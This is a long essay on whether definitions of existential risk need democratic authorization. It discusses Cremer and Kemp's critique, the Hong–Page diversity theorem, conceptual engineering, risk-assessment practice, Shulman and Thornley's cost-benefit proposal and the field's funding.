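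Cremer and Kemp also find hidden values in Ord's policy advice. Ord considers artificial intelligence the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he supports research into safe versions of it over delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They suspect that he either assumes nobody can stop the technology or wants its benefits. But this advice doesn't follow from his definition. Someone who cared only about extinction could give the same advice because they believed a ban would fail, and someone who accepted Ord's definition could instead support delaying the technology for a century to protect the rest of the future.

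### Why the public should decide

Cremer and Kemp take their idea of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. She describes it as rule by the many, who think in different ways, have equal power, deliberate together and then combine their preferences, for instance by voting. Cremer and Kemp have three reasons for wanting more democracy.

One reason critics give is that humanity's future is a common project, so researchers who say they are protecting the whole species need compelling grounds for ignoring the wishes of most of its members. This is an argument about fairness, so it would hold even if the researchers were better judges than the public. It applies most clearly to decisions about which futures to pursue and which dangers to accept along the way.

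Critics also argue that voters restrain extreme measures. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, a figure Bostrom regards as conservative, then reducing the chance of extinction by one in ten million would save a billion lives in expectation. Someone who followed this arithmetic strictly might let a billion living people die for a slightly larger reduction. Cremer and Kemp think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would consider such a trade, since they would be among the people at risk. They add that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. They also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers.

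The historical record is less reassuring. The United States was a democracy when it built its nuclear arsenal and, as Cremer and Kemp themselves complain, gave one person the authority to launch it. Voters' self-interest also does little to protect foreigners or people not yet born. And public caution can do harm, as when people reject nuclear power and burn coal instead.

The remaining argument is that diverse groups judge better. It would give even a convinced total utilitarian a reason to consult the public, but its mathematical basis has drawn much criticism.

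### Do diverse groups judge better?

Cremer and Kemp rely on Hong and Page's (2004) *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. An example from Romaniega's (2023) *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* shows how Hong and Page's model works. A problem has four possible answers, a, b, c and d, in order from worst to best. The solver with the best average result can improve a to b and c to d, but can't improve b. A weaker solver can only improve b to c. Starting from a, the best solver stops at b, and so would a group of its copies. If the best solver and the weaker one take turns, they go from a to b to c to d.

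Hong and Page also ran computer simulations, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Each problem had 2,000 possible answers with random scores from 1 to 100, and the nine simple search programs on each team took turns looking for an answer with a high score. Over 1,000 problems, teams chosen at random averaged 94.8, while teams of the nine best programs averaged 92.5. The random team scored higher 97.6 percent of the time. The best programs tended to use similar methods, so they often stopped at the same answers.

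Landemore applies the result to politics. Nobody knows in advance which problems a country will face, so nobody can pick the right experts for them. In her view, including everyone on equal terms is the best way to get the variety of thinking a country needs.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem Hong and Page published with their simulation is false as stated, because it needs a further assumption that no two answers are equally good. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes fails alone, that all the solvers together always succeed, and that extra copies of one solver add nothing, so it follows immediately that the whole pool beats any number of copies of its best member. Thompson compared the procedure to drawing fifty solvers from a pool of six by rolling a die, which makes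 sense for computer programs but not for job applicants.

Thompson also reran the simulation and found that teams built to be as diverse as possible did worse than typical random teams. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the result. Grim and colleagues disagree. They report that later researchers found diverse teams that regularly beat random ones, and they consider the original simulation sound on its own terms.

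Their own objection is that the simulation contains no experts. Its scores are completely random, so a program that does best on one problem was only lucky and will probably do badly on the next. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring answers similar scores, some programs did well consistently, and teams of these programs typically beat the more diverse teams.

Expertise is more useful for some questions about existential risk than for others. Volcanologists have studied past eruptions, so a random group of citizens is unlikely to predict the next one better than they would. But nobody has a track record in predicting human extinction, so Cremer and Kemp have a better case for consulting people who think differently when estimating the overall risk.

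A more important limitation here is that Hong and Page assume all the solvers agree on how good each answer is, as Romaniega points out. In the four-answer example, everybody prefers d to c. If one solver preferred c, she would undo the other's last step and the two would never finish. People arguing about existential risk disagree in this way about how good the stable society without new technology would be, and the theorem doesn't show who is right. At most, it supports using diverse groups to answer factual questions, such as how likely a pandemic is to kill everyone. A research institute could do that by hiring more widely, without a public mandate.

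Cremer and Kemp also mention promising results from real deliberative experiments, which the mathematical criticism doesn't affect.

### What Cremer and Kemp ask for

Cremer and Kemp want to divide the field's work into four subjects. "Extinction ethics" would ask whether human extinction is good or bad, and "existential ethics" would ask which forms of society are good. The other two subjects, which are more scientific, would study the causes of global catastrophes and the causes of extinction. Researchers could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without having to decide what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp accept that the separation will never be complete, because risk analysis always involves some judgment and deciding whether a preventive measure is proportionate requires ethics.

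Critics also want the field to include a wider range of backgrounds, beliefs and professions. They say analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. They ask researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and to learn from climate science and disaster research, where analysts study how vulnerable societies are as well as what might hit them.

Their most demanding proposal is that policy recommendations for reducing risk should pass through deliberative assemblies and "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens". This goes beyond consultation because citizens could reject the recommendations. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) similarly say that the assessment and governance of extreme climate risks must be legitimate and democratic.

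Cremer and Kemp don't ask for a public vote on the definition of existential risk. Their first proposal, a definition that covers only extinction, would even weaken the case for a vote, since the public would have much less to authorize.

A critic who thinks the definition itself needs a democratic mandate must defend three further claims. The first is that researchers can't or won't remove the contested values from it. The second is that the definition has effects that later approval of policies can't correct. This could be true if the definition influences which dangers researchers study and which proposals they write, because an assembly can't choose a proposal that nobody thought of. The third is that this influence requires permission in advance, even though citizens could reject the concept later or ask other researchers for different proposals.

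### Torres's different objection

The philosopher Émile Torres, another well-known critic of longtermism, objects instead to the values themselves. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. On an "equivalence view", which Torres holds, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On this view, nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose not to have children and humanity gradually disappeared. On a "further-loss view", being extinct is also bad, because of what humanity would miss. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held a view of this kind, and wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

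If a worldwide referendum endorsed the techno-utopian approach, much of Cremer and Kemp's objection would no longer apply, but Torres could still say that the voters were mistaken. Torres might well lose such a vote. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the reasons participants supported most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations, both of which go beyond the harm to those who die.

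### Can an unpopular view be right?

Defenders of the field reply that popularity is a poor guide to moral truth. A few centuries ago most people accepted cruelty to animals and the subordination of women, and many accepted slavery. Reformers such as Jeremy Bentham were right to argue against the majority. Cremer and Kemp agree that how representative a view is does not show whether it is right, but they write that relying on a single unusual view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is correct.

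Critics could answer that existential risk is different because it concerns all of humanity, but this distinction is weak. Slavery and the treatment of women also concerned enormous numbers of people, and their scale made it more urgent for reformers to speak.

A better answer for critics is that this minority has power. Reformers who campaigned for women or slaves were often asking people like themselves to give up privileges. Existential risk researchers, as Cremer and Kemp describe them, work mostly at elite universities or around San Francisco, have billionaires among their supporters and advise governments directly. Much of what they recommend, such as preparing for pandemics, would help people with no power at all, and their influence doesn't make them wrong about extinction. But it does affect how their ideas become policy. Opponents of slavery had to win over a hostile public and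 then a parliament, either of which could refuse. A researcher who persuades a prime minister's adviser may face no such test. Critics can reasonably ask for one before a government acts on the advice, whether or not the public helped write the definition.

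## Is proposing a concept different from setting policy?

Defenders of the field reply that Bostrom didn't need permission in 2002 because he was only proposing a term and a definition, which anyone could ignore. A government does need permission to tax its citizens to prevent existential catastrophe, whatever terms philosophers use.

The reply looks strongest when we imagine requiring a democratic mandate for a concept. Suppose the public voted on Bostrom's definition and rejected it. Either researchers could go on using it, in which case the vote was only an opinion poll, or someone would have to stop them from publishing it, which is censorship. The same rule would also silence critics such as Cremer and Kemp, since no electorate approved their proposal to narrow existential risk to extinction or their idea of a "techno-utopian approach". Public debate about humanity's future could hardly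 begin if nobody were allowed to name a danger until a majority agreed it was one.

A definition rarely passes directly from a philosophy journal into law. Professions, grant-makers and government agencies may adopt it first, and some of these bodies can disadvantage people who prefer a different definition.

### From proposal to binding rule

An astronomer might propose lowering the size at which an asteroid counts as a possible cause of global catastrophe from a kilometre across to 100 metres. Publishing that figure gives the astronomer no power over anyone. Colleagues can cite it, dispute it or ignore it.

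Suppose the committee that allocates time on survey telescopes adopts 100 metres as its standard. A colleague who still thinks the threshold should be a kilometre can say so, but she may lose telescope time if her application relies on the larger figure. If a legislature writes 100 metres into a law requiring the space agency to find every object of that size, taxpayers must pay for the search, even if they have never heard of the threshold.

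The number is the same throughout, but the committee is the first to have authority over other people, because it can put people who disagree with it at a disadvantage. Its authority covers only people who want telescope time, and they can complain to whoever appointed it. The legislature's authority covers everyone, and voters can replace the legislators. Whether a definition needs authorization therefore depends on how it is used. The astronomer's paper needs none, and the law clearly does. The committee is the difficult case because it has real power over a small group and indirectly affects everyone else.

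No such committee backs Bostrom's wording, and no professional body obliges researchers to use it. RAND's authors were free to choose a narrower meaning. Employers and funders could still reward people who use Bostrom's wording, but it would take evidence to show whether they have.

### Experts and bosses

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that those people should therefore rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

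Estlund used the argument against the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), where he discussed giving more votes to economists or college graduates. He argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups know best, so the groups' knowledge can't justify enforcing their decisions on everyone. In a follow-up, Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he accepted that a majority also bosses people and that some bosses are legitimate, but he argued that a boss needs a better justification than "because I know best".

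Even if a philosopher is right that a stable society without new technology would waste most of humanity's potential, it doesn't follow that the philosopher, or a government that agreed, would be entitled to force the society to build the technology. Bostrom's remark that national sovereignty is no excuse for inaction against a major existential risk also needs a further premise. One such premise is that a country may not endanger everyone else and then cite its sovereignty to avoid interference. But that premise is about harm to others and doesn't depend on anyone's expertise about humanity's potential. It would apply equally to a country that was careless with an ordinary virus.

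The philosopher Fabienne Peter adds in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. Existential risk is an extreme example, since nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

Estlund's distinction also protects experts. If knowing best doesn't make someone the boss, an expert can claim to know best without claiming to be the boss. Much of the case for academic freedom depends on this distinction. A university can let its scholars defend unpopular views about death, religion or the family partly because publishing a view doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. Academic freedom protects a scholar from being silenced, but it doesn't entitle her to a grant, an audience or a seat on an advisory board. A private foundation wouldn't violate anyone's academic freedom by moving its money from research on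 humanity's potential to research on extinction.

### Could a democracy enforce a concept?

Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that a government would endanger both liberalism and democracy if it imposed a concept on everyone, even one the public had approved. Conceptual engineering is the deliberate design or revision of concepts. Philosophers who practise it often regret that they can't get other people to adopt their improvements, but Queloz and Bieber think this difficulty is largely a good thing.

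They accept that a society could remove it by setting up a "Ministry of Conceptual Engineering" with enough power over education and public language to decide which concepts people use. Their liberal argument against such a ministry comes from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who wanted political arrangements to guard above all against cruelty and the abuse of power. On this view, an institution should have only as much power as we would risk seeing in the wrong hands, and a ministry with the power to improve concepts could also use it to corrupt them.

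Queloz and Bieber's main historical example is the word "heroism" in Nazi Germany. Victor Klemperer, who chronicled the regime's language, found that young people still used the word in the Nazi sense after the war without realising it. They had learned this sense without being given a definition, by hearing the word applied more and more exclusively to military daring over twelve years. Queloz and Bieber also doubt that a ministry would abolish oppressive concepts, because powerful people tend to benefit from them and would probably capture the ministry.

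The democratic argument applies even if the ministry only carries out the decisions of an elected assembly. Democratic government requires the consent of the governed, and people use concepts such as legitimacy to decide whether to consent. A ministry that controls what people mean by "legitimate" can therefore produce the consent that is supposed to restrain it.

Suppose schools taught every child that a legitimate government protects humanity's long-term potential. The government then postponed elections indefinitely, on the grounds that a change of policy would put that potential at risk. Citizens who had learned no other idea of legitimacy would struggle to explain what was wrong. Most might sincerely consent, but the government would have manufactured their consent. A fair initial vote on the concept wouldn't solve the problem, because the concept would influence how people thought at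 every later vote.

This objection is a problem for anyone who thinks a democratic mandate would entitle a government to enforce a definition of existential risk. It does not count against a public vote that merely expressed approval. Queloz and Bieber think the objection weakens as control over concepts decreases, and that other benefits could outweigh it.

In their view, good intentions are not much of a safeguard. People who share a goal can reasonably disagree about which concept would serve it, since nobody can foresee how others will use a concept once it spreads. Nationalist and antisemitic movements exploited Nietzsche's idea of the *Übermensch*, although he abhorred them. Some historians argue that even the concept of human rights helped to legitimize Western interventions. Two people who both want humanity to survive could likewise disagree about whether talk of "potential" helps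 or gives governments an excuse for emergency powers.

Critics of the field can also draw on Queloz and Bieber's argument, which includes private actors and the "ideologically influential" among the powerful people whom liberals should worry about. A foundation rich enough to make a whole field use its vocabulary would therefore be a concern even if no law required anyone to use it. Queloz and Bieber hope instead that concepts will have to compete openly for readers' acceptance.

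### When professions control their vocabulary

Some professions control their concepts, and Queloz and Bieber think they should. The World Health Organization publishes and regularly revises a classification of diseases so that doctors, insurers and regulators mean the same thing by the same name. The legal profession has central authorities that decide what legal terms mean within a jurisdiction, and it trains its members to follow those decisions. In both cases people need to coordinate, and confusion could do serious harm.

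Queloz and Bieber place three checks on this kind of control. The controlling body should have power only within a restricted domain, it should be transparent about redesigning a concept, and the people in charge should be accountable, for instance because members can vote them out.

Existential risk researchers have a reason to share a vocabulary similar to that of doctors, though a weaker one. Nobody can usefully compare two estimates of existential risk if one counts only extinctions and the other also counts permanent dictatorships. A professional association might therefore choose one definition for its journals and surveys.

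The definition would pass the test of a restricted domain if its rule applied only to those publications. The subject's enormous scope would not matter, since a classification of diseases also concerns everyone who might fall ill. This would become a problem if officials adopted the definition along with the numbers. Suppose a national risk register reported a 5 percent existential risk from some technology, and ministers didn't know that most of this figure came from futures in which everybody survived. A convention among specialists would then guide public spending without the ministers' knowledge. An agency could avoid this by asking for a separate estimate of the chance of extinction.

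Bostrom was fairly transparent about his definition. He presented it as a definition and gave reasons for it, which is the practice Queloz and Bieber commend in contemporary philosophy. But readers can know that someone has redefined a term without knowing which values the new definition contains, which is Cremer and Kemp's objection to the more abstract definitions. Researchers could largely fix this by stating in one sentence, next to each estimate, whether a stable society without new technology would count as a catastrophe.

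The field is weakest on accountability, since no members' association elects the people who write its definitions. Readers can drop a term, but that power is more like a customer's than a voter's. However, Queloz and Bieber demand accountability only from people with the power to implement the changes they propose. Under that standard, a foundation that funded only researchers who used a certain definition would have to be accountable, but a philosopher who merely proposed one in a journal article would not.

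The checks also support one another. Doctors control medical terms but not how patients, journalists and legislators talk, so these outsiders can criticise a classification in their own words. People outside existential risk studies can do the same as long as they have words such as "extinction" and "catastrophe" and their own ideas of a good society.

### Why should anyone accept the concept?

A philosopher who cannot force a concept on anyone still owes people a reason to adopt it. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) asks why people should let a new concept guide how they think and act, and calls this the "authority problem." A concept has more authority in this sense when people have better reasons to use it in running their own lives. This is different from a government's right to rule.

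Greater precision is often not a good enough reason to adopt a new concept. Queloz borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone who asks for a knife to cut bread won't be grateful for a razor blade just because it is sharper. In logic, people already want precision, so a more precise concept serves them. Elsewhere, a new concept has to serve other concerns that people already had. Ronald Dworkin, for instance, defined liberty so that it could not conflict with equality. Bernard Williams objected that people care about liberty because they don't want to be in someone else's power, and that a new definition doesn't remove this concern or its conflict with equality.

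Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe is considerably more precise than everyday talk about the end of the world, which helps researchers compare scenarios. A citizen deciding what to worry about needs a different reason to use the concept. She probably has one for much of what it covers, since most people think extinction would be bad and almost anyone has grounds to fear a permanent dictatorship. It is much less clear which of her concerns she would serve by also counting a billion years of contented life without new technology as an existential catastrophe. If it serves none of them, she has little reason to use the concept in that case, and a majority vote wouldn't give her one.

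People can also understand a concept without living by it. In an example Queloz takes from the philosopher Adrian Moore, an ethnographer may know exactly what the Sabbath requires but not observe it. Similarly, a minister can read a report on existential risk, note which futures its authors count as catastrophes, and then judge by other standards. How much the definition influences policy depends partly on whether ministers use other standards or adopt the authors' categories.

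### Concepts that spread without a ministry

The philosopher Christian Nimtz replied in 2024 that Queloz and Bieber had overstated the political danger because they considered only control from above. In his view, people can also spread a new usage through social norms. For example, villagers who have never thought much about hygiene may still keep to an inconvenient hygiene routine because community leaders do so and think everyone should.

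Nimtz describes how a campaigner could do the same with a word. The campaigner finds a group that is sympathetic to the new usage and that most people follow, or could come to follow. She persuades the group to adopt the usage, then persuades everybody else to follow the group and to believe that its members have good reasons. Most people don't have to find those reasons convincing themselves. The group may consist of experts, but it could also be a loose network of ordinary neighbours. Since the campaigner relies on persuasion throughout, Nimtz thinks the method poses far less risk to liberal democracy than a ministry would.

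He also describes a "dark" version, in which a group declares itself the authority, treats any other usage as intolerable and threatens to humiliate dissenters publicly. This version doesn't need a ministry either, and he suspects it often works better. He concludes that the danger depends on how people spread a concept, so an argument about ministries can't show that spreading concepts effectively is undemocratic in general.

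The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Queloz and Bieber object to enforcement and want people who design concepts to have to persuade others. But Nimtz's account is a better model of existential risk studies than a ministry is. A junior researcher may cite Bostrom's definition because respected colleagues cite it, without having compared it with others. That is harmless if she could use another definition without penalty, but more worrying if reviewers or grant-makers would hold that choice against her.

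Nimtz's account also gives the critics some support. He acknowledges that a norm can take hold when only a minority believes in it for its own sake. A small group could therefore persuade a field, and the field could persuade officials, without any coercion and without most people ever considering the idea. Although nobody would have acted illiberally, it would be unreasonable to call the result public approval.

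### Can science be kept apart from policy?

American regulators have worked on a version of this problem for decades. By the early 1980s, government decisions about substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde had become controversial, and Congress requested a study of how agencies assess risks. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Slovic, who later called defining risk an exercise in power, sat on the committee that wrote it.

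The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means using the available facts to determine how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management means weighing the possible responses and choosing one in light of economic, social and political concerns. On this model, a scientist estimates how many cancers a chemical causes, and an official decides whether to ban it. The defenders divide the work on existential risk similarly, with researchers defining and estimating the dangers and governments deciding what to do.

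But the committee recognized that assessors have to make policy choices when the data are incomplete. For example, they may know what a chemical does at high doses and have to pick a mathematical model to estimate what it does at low ones. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It wanted agencies to explain them in writing and follow common guidelines, so that outsiders could distinguish them from the evidence.

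The committee also rejected proposals to move risk assessment into a separate organisation, because assessors and decision-makers need to talk to each other. Warner North, a committee member, later emphasised in a talk summarised by the National Academies that the committee had recommended a conceptual distinction, not a separation. He thought practice had arguably gone too far in keeping the two apart.

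In 1996 the Council published *Understanding Risk*, which located judgment even earlier. One of its chapters, the National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, explains that people make consequential choices as soon as they decide what the problem is. An analyst concerned about chlorine pollution can study a narrow class of compounds such as dioxins, or she can study the thousands of compounds known as organochlorines and treat chlorine itself as the risk. The narrow definition invites measures against dioxins, while the broad one raises the question of whether industry should use so much chlorine at all. Toxicology should inform the choice but can't settle it, and either definition may leave the chemical industry or campaigners against pollution dissatisfied.

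California's campaign against the Mediterranean fruit fly, an agricultural pest, faced a similar problem. Officials assumed that the flies had arrived recently and that spraying the insecticide malathion would eradicate them, so the analysis focused largely on how the spray would affect residents. Critics thought the flies had been breeding in the state for some time. If so, spraying could not eradicate them, and the state needed to study biological methods of control. Studying malathion's health effects, however carefully, would not have revealed that option.

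These examples weaken the defenders' reply, because in each the definition of the problem can remove options before officials see them. If an existential risk is any threat to humanity's potential, technological stagnation may count as one, and faster research becomes a possible way to reduce risk. If existential risk means extinction, stagnation matters only if it makes extinction more likely. Officials who approve or reject individual proposals may never notice that the definition affected which proposals reached them.

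The reply holds in a weaker form, because people can challenge a definition before anyone acts on it. Chester, a small industrial city in Pennsylvania with many low-income African American residents, already had two oil refineries and a waste incinerator when someone proposed a soil decontamination plant. The state's environmental agency planned to estimate the additional health risk from that plant alone. Community representatives objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution, and the regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to assess the city's pollution as a whole. The residents didn't need to have authorized the original definition of the problem, but they did need a chance to contest it while the decision was still open and an agency willing to listen.

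### Testing the policy instead

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply the democratic test to policy. Both have links to the field they advise. When the paper came out, Carl Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and Elliott Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by strong longtermism would place extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions, medical care and the arts to pay for projects such as isolated underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call this policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it.

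They propose that governments instead use standard cost-benefit analysis, which starts from what citizens will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If people will typically pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them would together pay $7 million to prevent an average of one death. The US Department of Transportation uses values between about $7 million and $16.5 million per death prevented.

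Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, and research on the safety of artificial intelligence. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The package would therefore save a little over 180,000 American lives on average:

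0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million.

At $7 million each, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the case doesn't rely on the value of future generations, let alone posthuman ones.

Some measures, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe, would do little for present people. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund these only as much as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. They think longtermists could try to persuade people to contribute more, but shouldn't press the government to spend more than people are willing to pay.

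Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit, because each further measure tends to achieve less than the one before. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading widely and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. A measure that halves one of these chances reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, but a second measure that halves the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

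If they are right, people with very different views about humanity's potential could support many of the same policies. The definition would still affect priorities. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 percent, and of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1 percent. With the same budget, a government trying to save lives would therefore probably spend more on preventing nuclear war than one trying to reduce existential risk.

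The proposal is limited as a test of democratic authorization because willingness to pay suggests what citizens would accept, not what they have accepted. A worker who demands higher wages for a dangerous job hasn't voted for a pathogen-monitoring system. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, so elected politicians have endorsed the general method, but legislators would still have to approve the spending.

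The definition of existential risk also affects the risk estimates, so a government that never adopted the philosophers' definition could still end up relying on numbers that depend on it. To show that the danger is substantial, Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures of 10 percent for artificial intelligence, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war into a 17 percent chance of global catastrophe over a century. But Ord's figure for artificial intelligence is for *existential* catastrophe, which he defines to include inescapable dystopias that might not kill 5 billion people. If such dystopias made up half of that 10 percent, the combined chance would fall to about 12.5 percent. The case for the package would probably still hold, because the $646 billion depends on how much the measures reduce the risk and not directly on the total.

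### Scholars who want influence

Critics answer that these scholars want to influence policy as well as propose concepts. Shulman and Thornley openly urge longtermists to put catastrophes on the policy agenda, and to support executive orders and laws that would make governments apply their test. They also recognise that the public may fear what longtermists would do with "imperfectly accountable power", so they propose that longtermists commit to staying within what citizens are willing to pay. This promise may reassure people, but citizens would still need some way to respond if longtermists broke it.

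The critics' answer shows that a researcher can't defend everything he does by pointing out that a definition binds nobody. If he writes a definition and later advises a minister to adopt a policy based on it, the harmlessness of the definition doesn't excuse the advice. People can fairly ask who pays him, which value judgments his estimates contain and whether the minister has heard from anyone who disagrees.

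But wanting influence doesn't create a duty to obtain a mandate. Trade unions, churches and environmental groups try to change policy, as Cremer and Kemp do, and democracies don't usually make them win a vote before they speak. A minister who takes their advice remains responsible for the decision. Critics who think the definition itself needs authorization still have to show that it has effects later votes on policy can't correct, and the ambitions of the people who wrote it aren't enough to show that.

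## Has the definition shaped agendas and funding?

A definition without legal force can still have power if it influences which dangers researchers study and which proposals reach officials. Voters can't easily correct this influence, because they never see the proposals it keeps out. Political scientists have studied this kind of power since the 1960s, and critics of existential risk studies can draw on their work. But citations, grants and laws only partly support the critics.

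### How ideas control agendas

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that politics has room for only a few of the conflicts people could have, so whoever chooses which ones has great influence over who wins. "The definition of the alternatives", he wrote, "is the supreme instrument of power." A town council that debates whether a new road should run east or west of the town has already set aside spending the money on buses.

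Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz extended the argument in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). Power is easy to see when one side wins a vote, but people also exercise it by keeping an issue from coming to a vote. Bachrach and Baratz imagined a professor who privately resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, then sits through the meeting in silence. Although nobody has threatened him or turned him down, he may fear that colleagues will think him disloyal, expect no one to agree with him, or assume that his proposal will get nowhere.

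This makes agenda-setting hard to prove, because there is no record of a decision that nobody made. Matthew Crenson found a partial solution in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary's air was similarly dirty, but it didn't pass one until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the reputation of US Steel, which dominated Gary and hardly needed to lobby.

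Experts can influence an agenda too. In the 1990s Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. He had studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean in the 1970s, when governments worried mainly about oil from tankers. Marine scientists, who had no power to tax or regulate, persuaded governments to treat sewage, industrial waste and farm run-off as part of the same problem.

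Existential risk studies fits Haas's description fairly well. However, experts can influence governments without their preferred definition having any effect, so the best evidence comes from risks that are existential under some definitions but not others. An engineered pandemic that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe under all of them, and a funder worried about one would spend the same money whichever definition it used. Grants for research on permanent dictatorship or technological stagnation would be better evidence that defining existential risk in terms of "potential" affects funding, because an extinction-only definition gives little reason to make them.

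### Who uses the term?

The field's literature has grown about fifteenfold since 2010, and researchers had cited Bostrom's two main papers more than a thousand times by 2021. Those citations show that people know the definition but not that it guides anyone's research, since some come from critics such as Cremer and Kemp, or from authors such as ÓhÉigeartaigh who go on to study only extinction. To measure the definition's influence, someone would have to check whether researchers who adopt it study different dangers than researchers who don't.

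The term has also reached international politics. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), UN Secretary-General António Guterres referred to existential risks and proposed regular UN reports on major global risks. The field already had a connection to the UN, whose Development Programme had published an essay by Ord on existential risk in its 2020 *Human Development Report*. Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024), a study of the field's lawyers based partly on 53 interviews, cites *Our Common Agenda* as one of several signs of growing official interest. In 2024 UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which opens with a warning about catastrophic and existential risks but defines neither term.

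British ministers have used the field's language loosely. Boris Johnson quoted Ord on humanity's youth in a 2021 speech to the UN General Assembly that urged countries to act on climate change, although Ord puts the existential risk from climate change over the next century at only about 1 in 1,000. Rishi Sunak's government acknowledged in 2023 that AI might pose an existential risk, a concern that did match the field's priorities.

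American officials use the term just as loosely. The political scientist Roger Pielke points out in *Global Existential Risks* that the US president and several federal agencies had called climate change an existential threat. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, used the phrase for climate change and pandemics in general. These speakers probably meant that the threats were extremely serious.

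Even people who work closely with the field have softened its definition. The advocates Bliss studied define existential risks as events that would cause extinction or permanently destroy a "meaningful existence for future generations". A billion years of contented life without new technology would presumably be meaningful, so it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe under their definition. The word "existential" has therefore spread much further than the idea of lost potential.

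### Where the money went

By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks by 1 December 2021. The total is about $332 million, though Cremer and Kemp note that some of the AI grants were unrelated to existential risk. Individual donors also mattered. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million soon after its founding, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked.

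The order of these sums matches Ord's ranking of the dangers, in which AI comes first and engineered pandemics second, far ahead of nuclear war and climate change. But Ord's book appeared in 2020, after Open Philanthropy had made many of the grants. A funder concerned only with extinction might have chosen the same order, and so might one that wanted to save lives in the present and thought other donors already spent enough on climate change.

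Open Philanthropy's own labels also give no evidence that Bostrom's definition shaped its funding. It listed its work on AI, biosecurity and forecasting under the broader heading "Global Catastrophic Risks", and none of its main headings mentioned humanity's potential.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger, its chief executive, reported in his annual letter that it had directed over $1 billion in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, which suggests that Good Ventures still supplied up to four fifths of the money.

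These totals cover every cause Coefficient Giving supports. According to *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), it approved over $400 million in 2025 to help people and farm animals. That leaves roughly $600 million of the total for everything else, including catastrophic risks. The two figures may count grants differently, but a single year's spending on catastrophic risks could well have exceeded everything Cremer and Kemp counted up to 2021.

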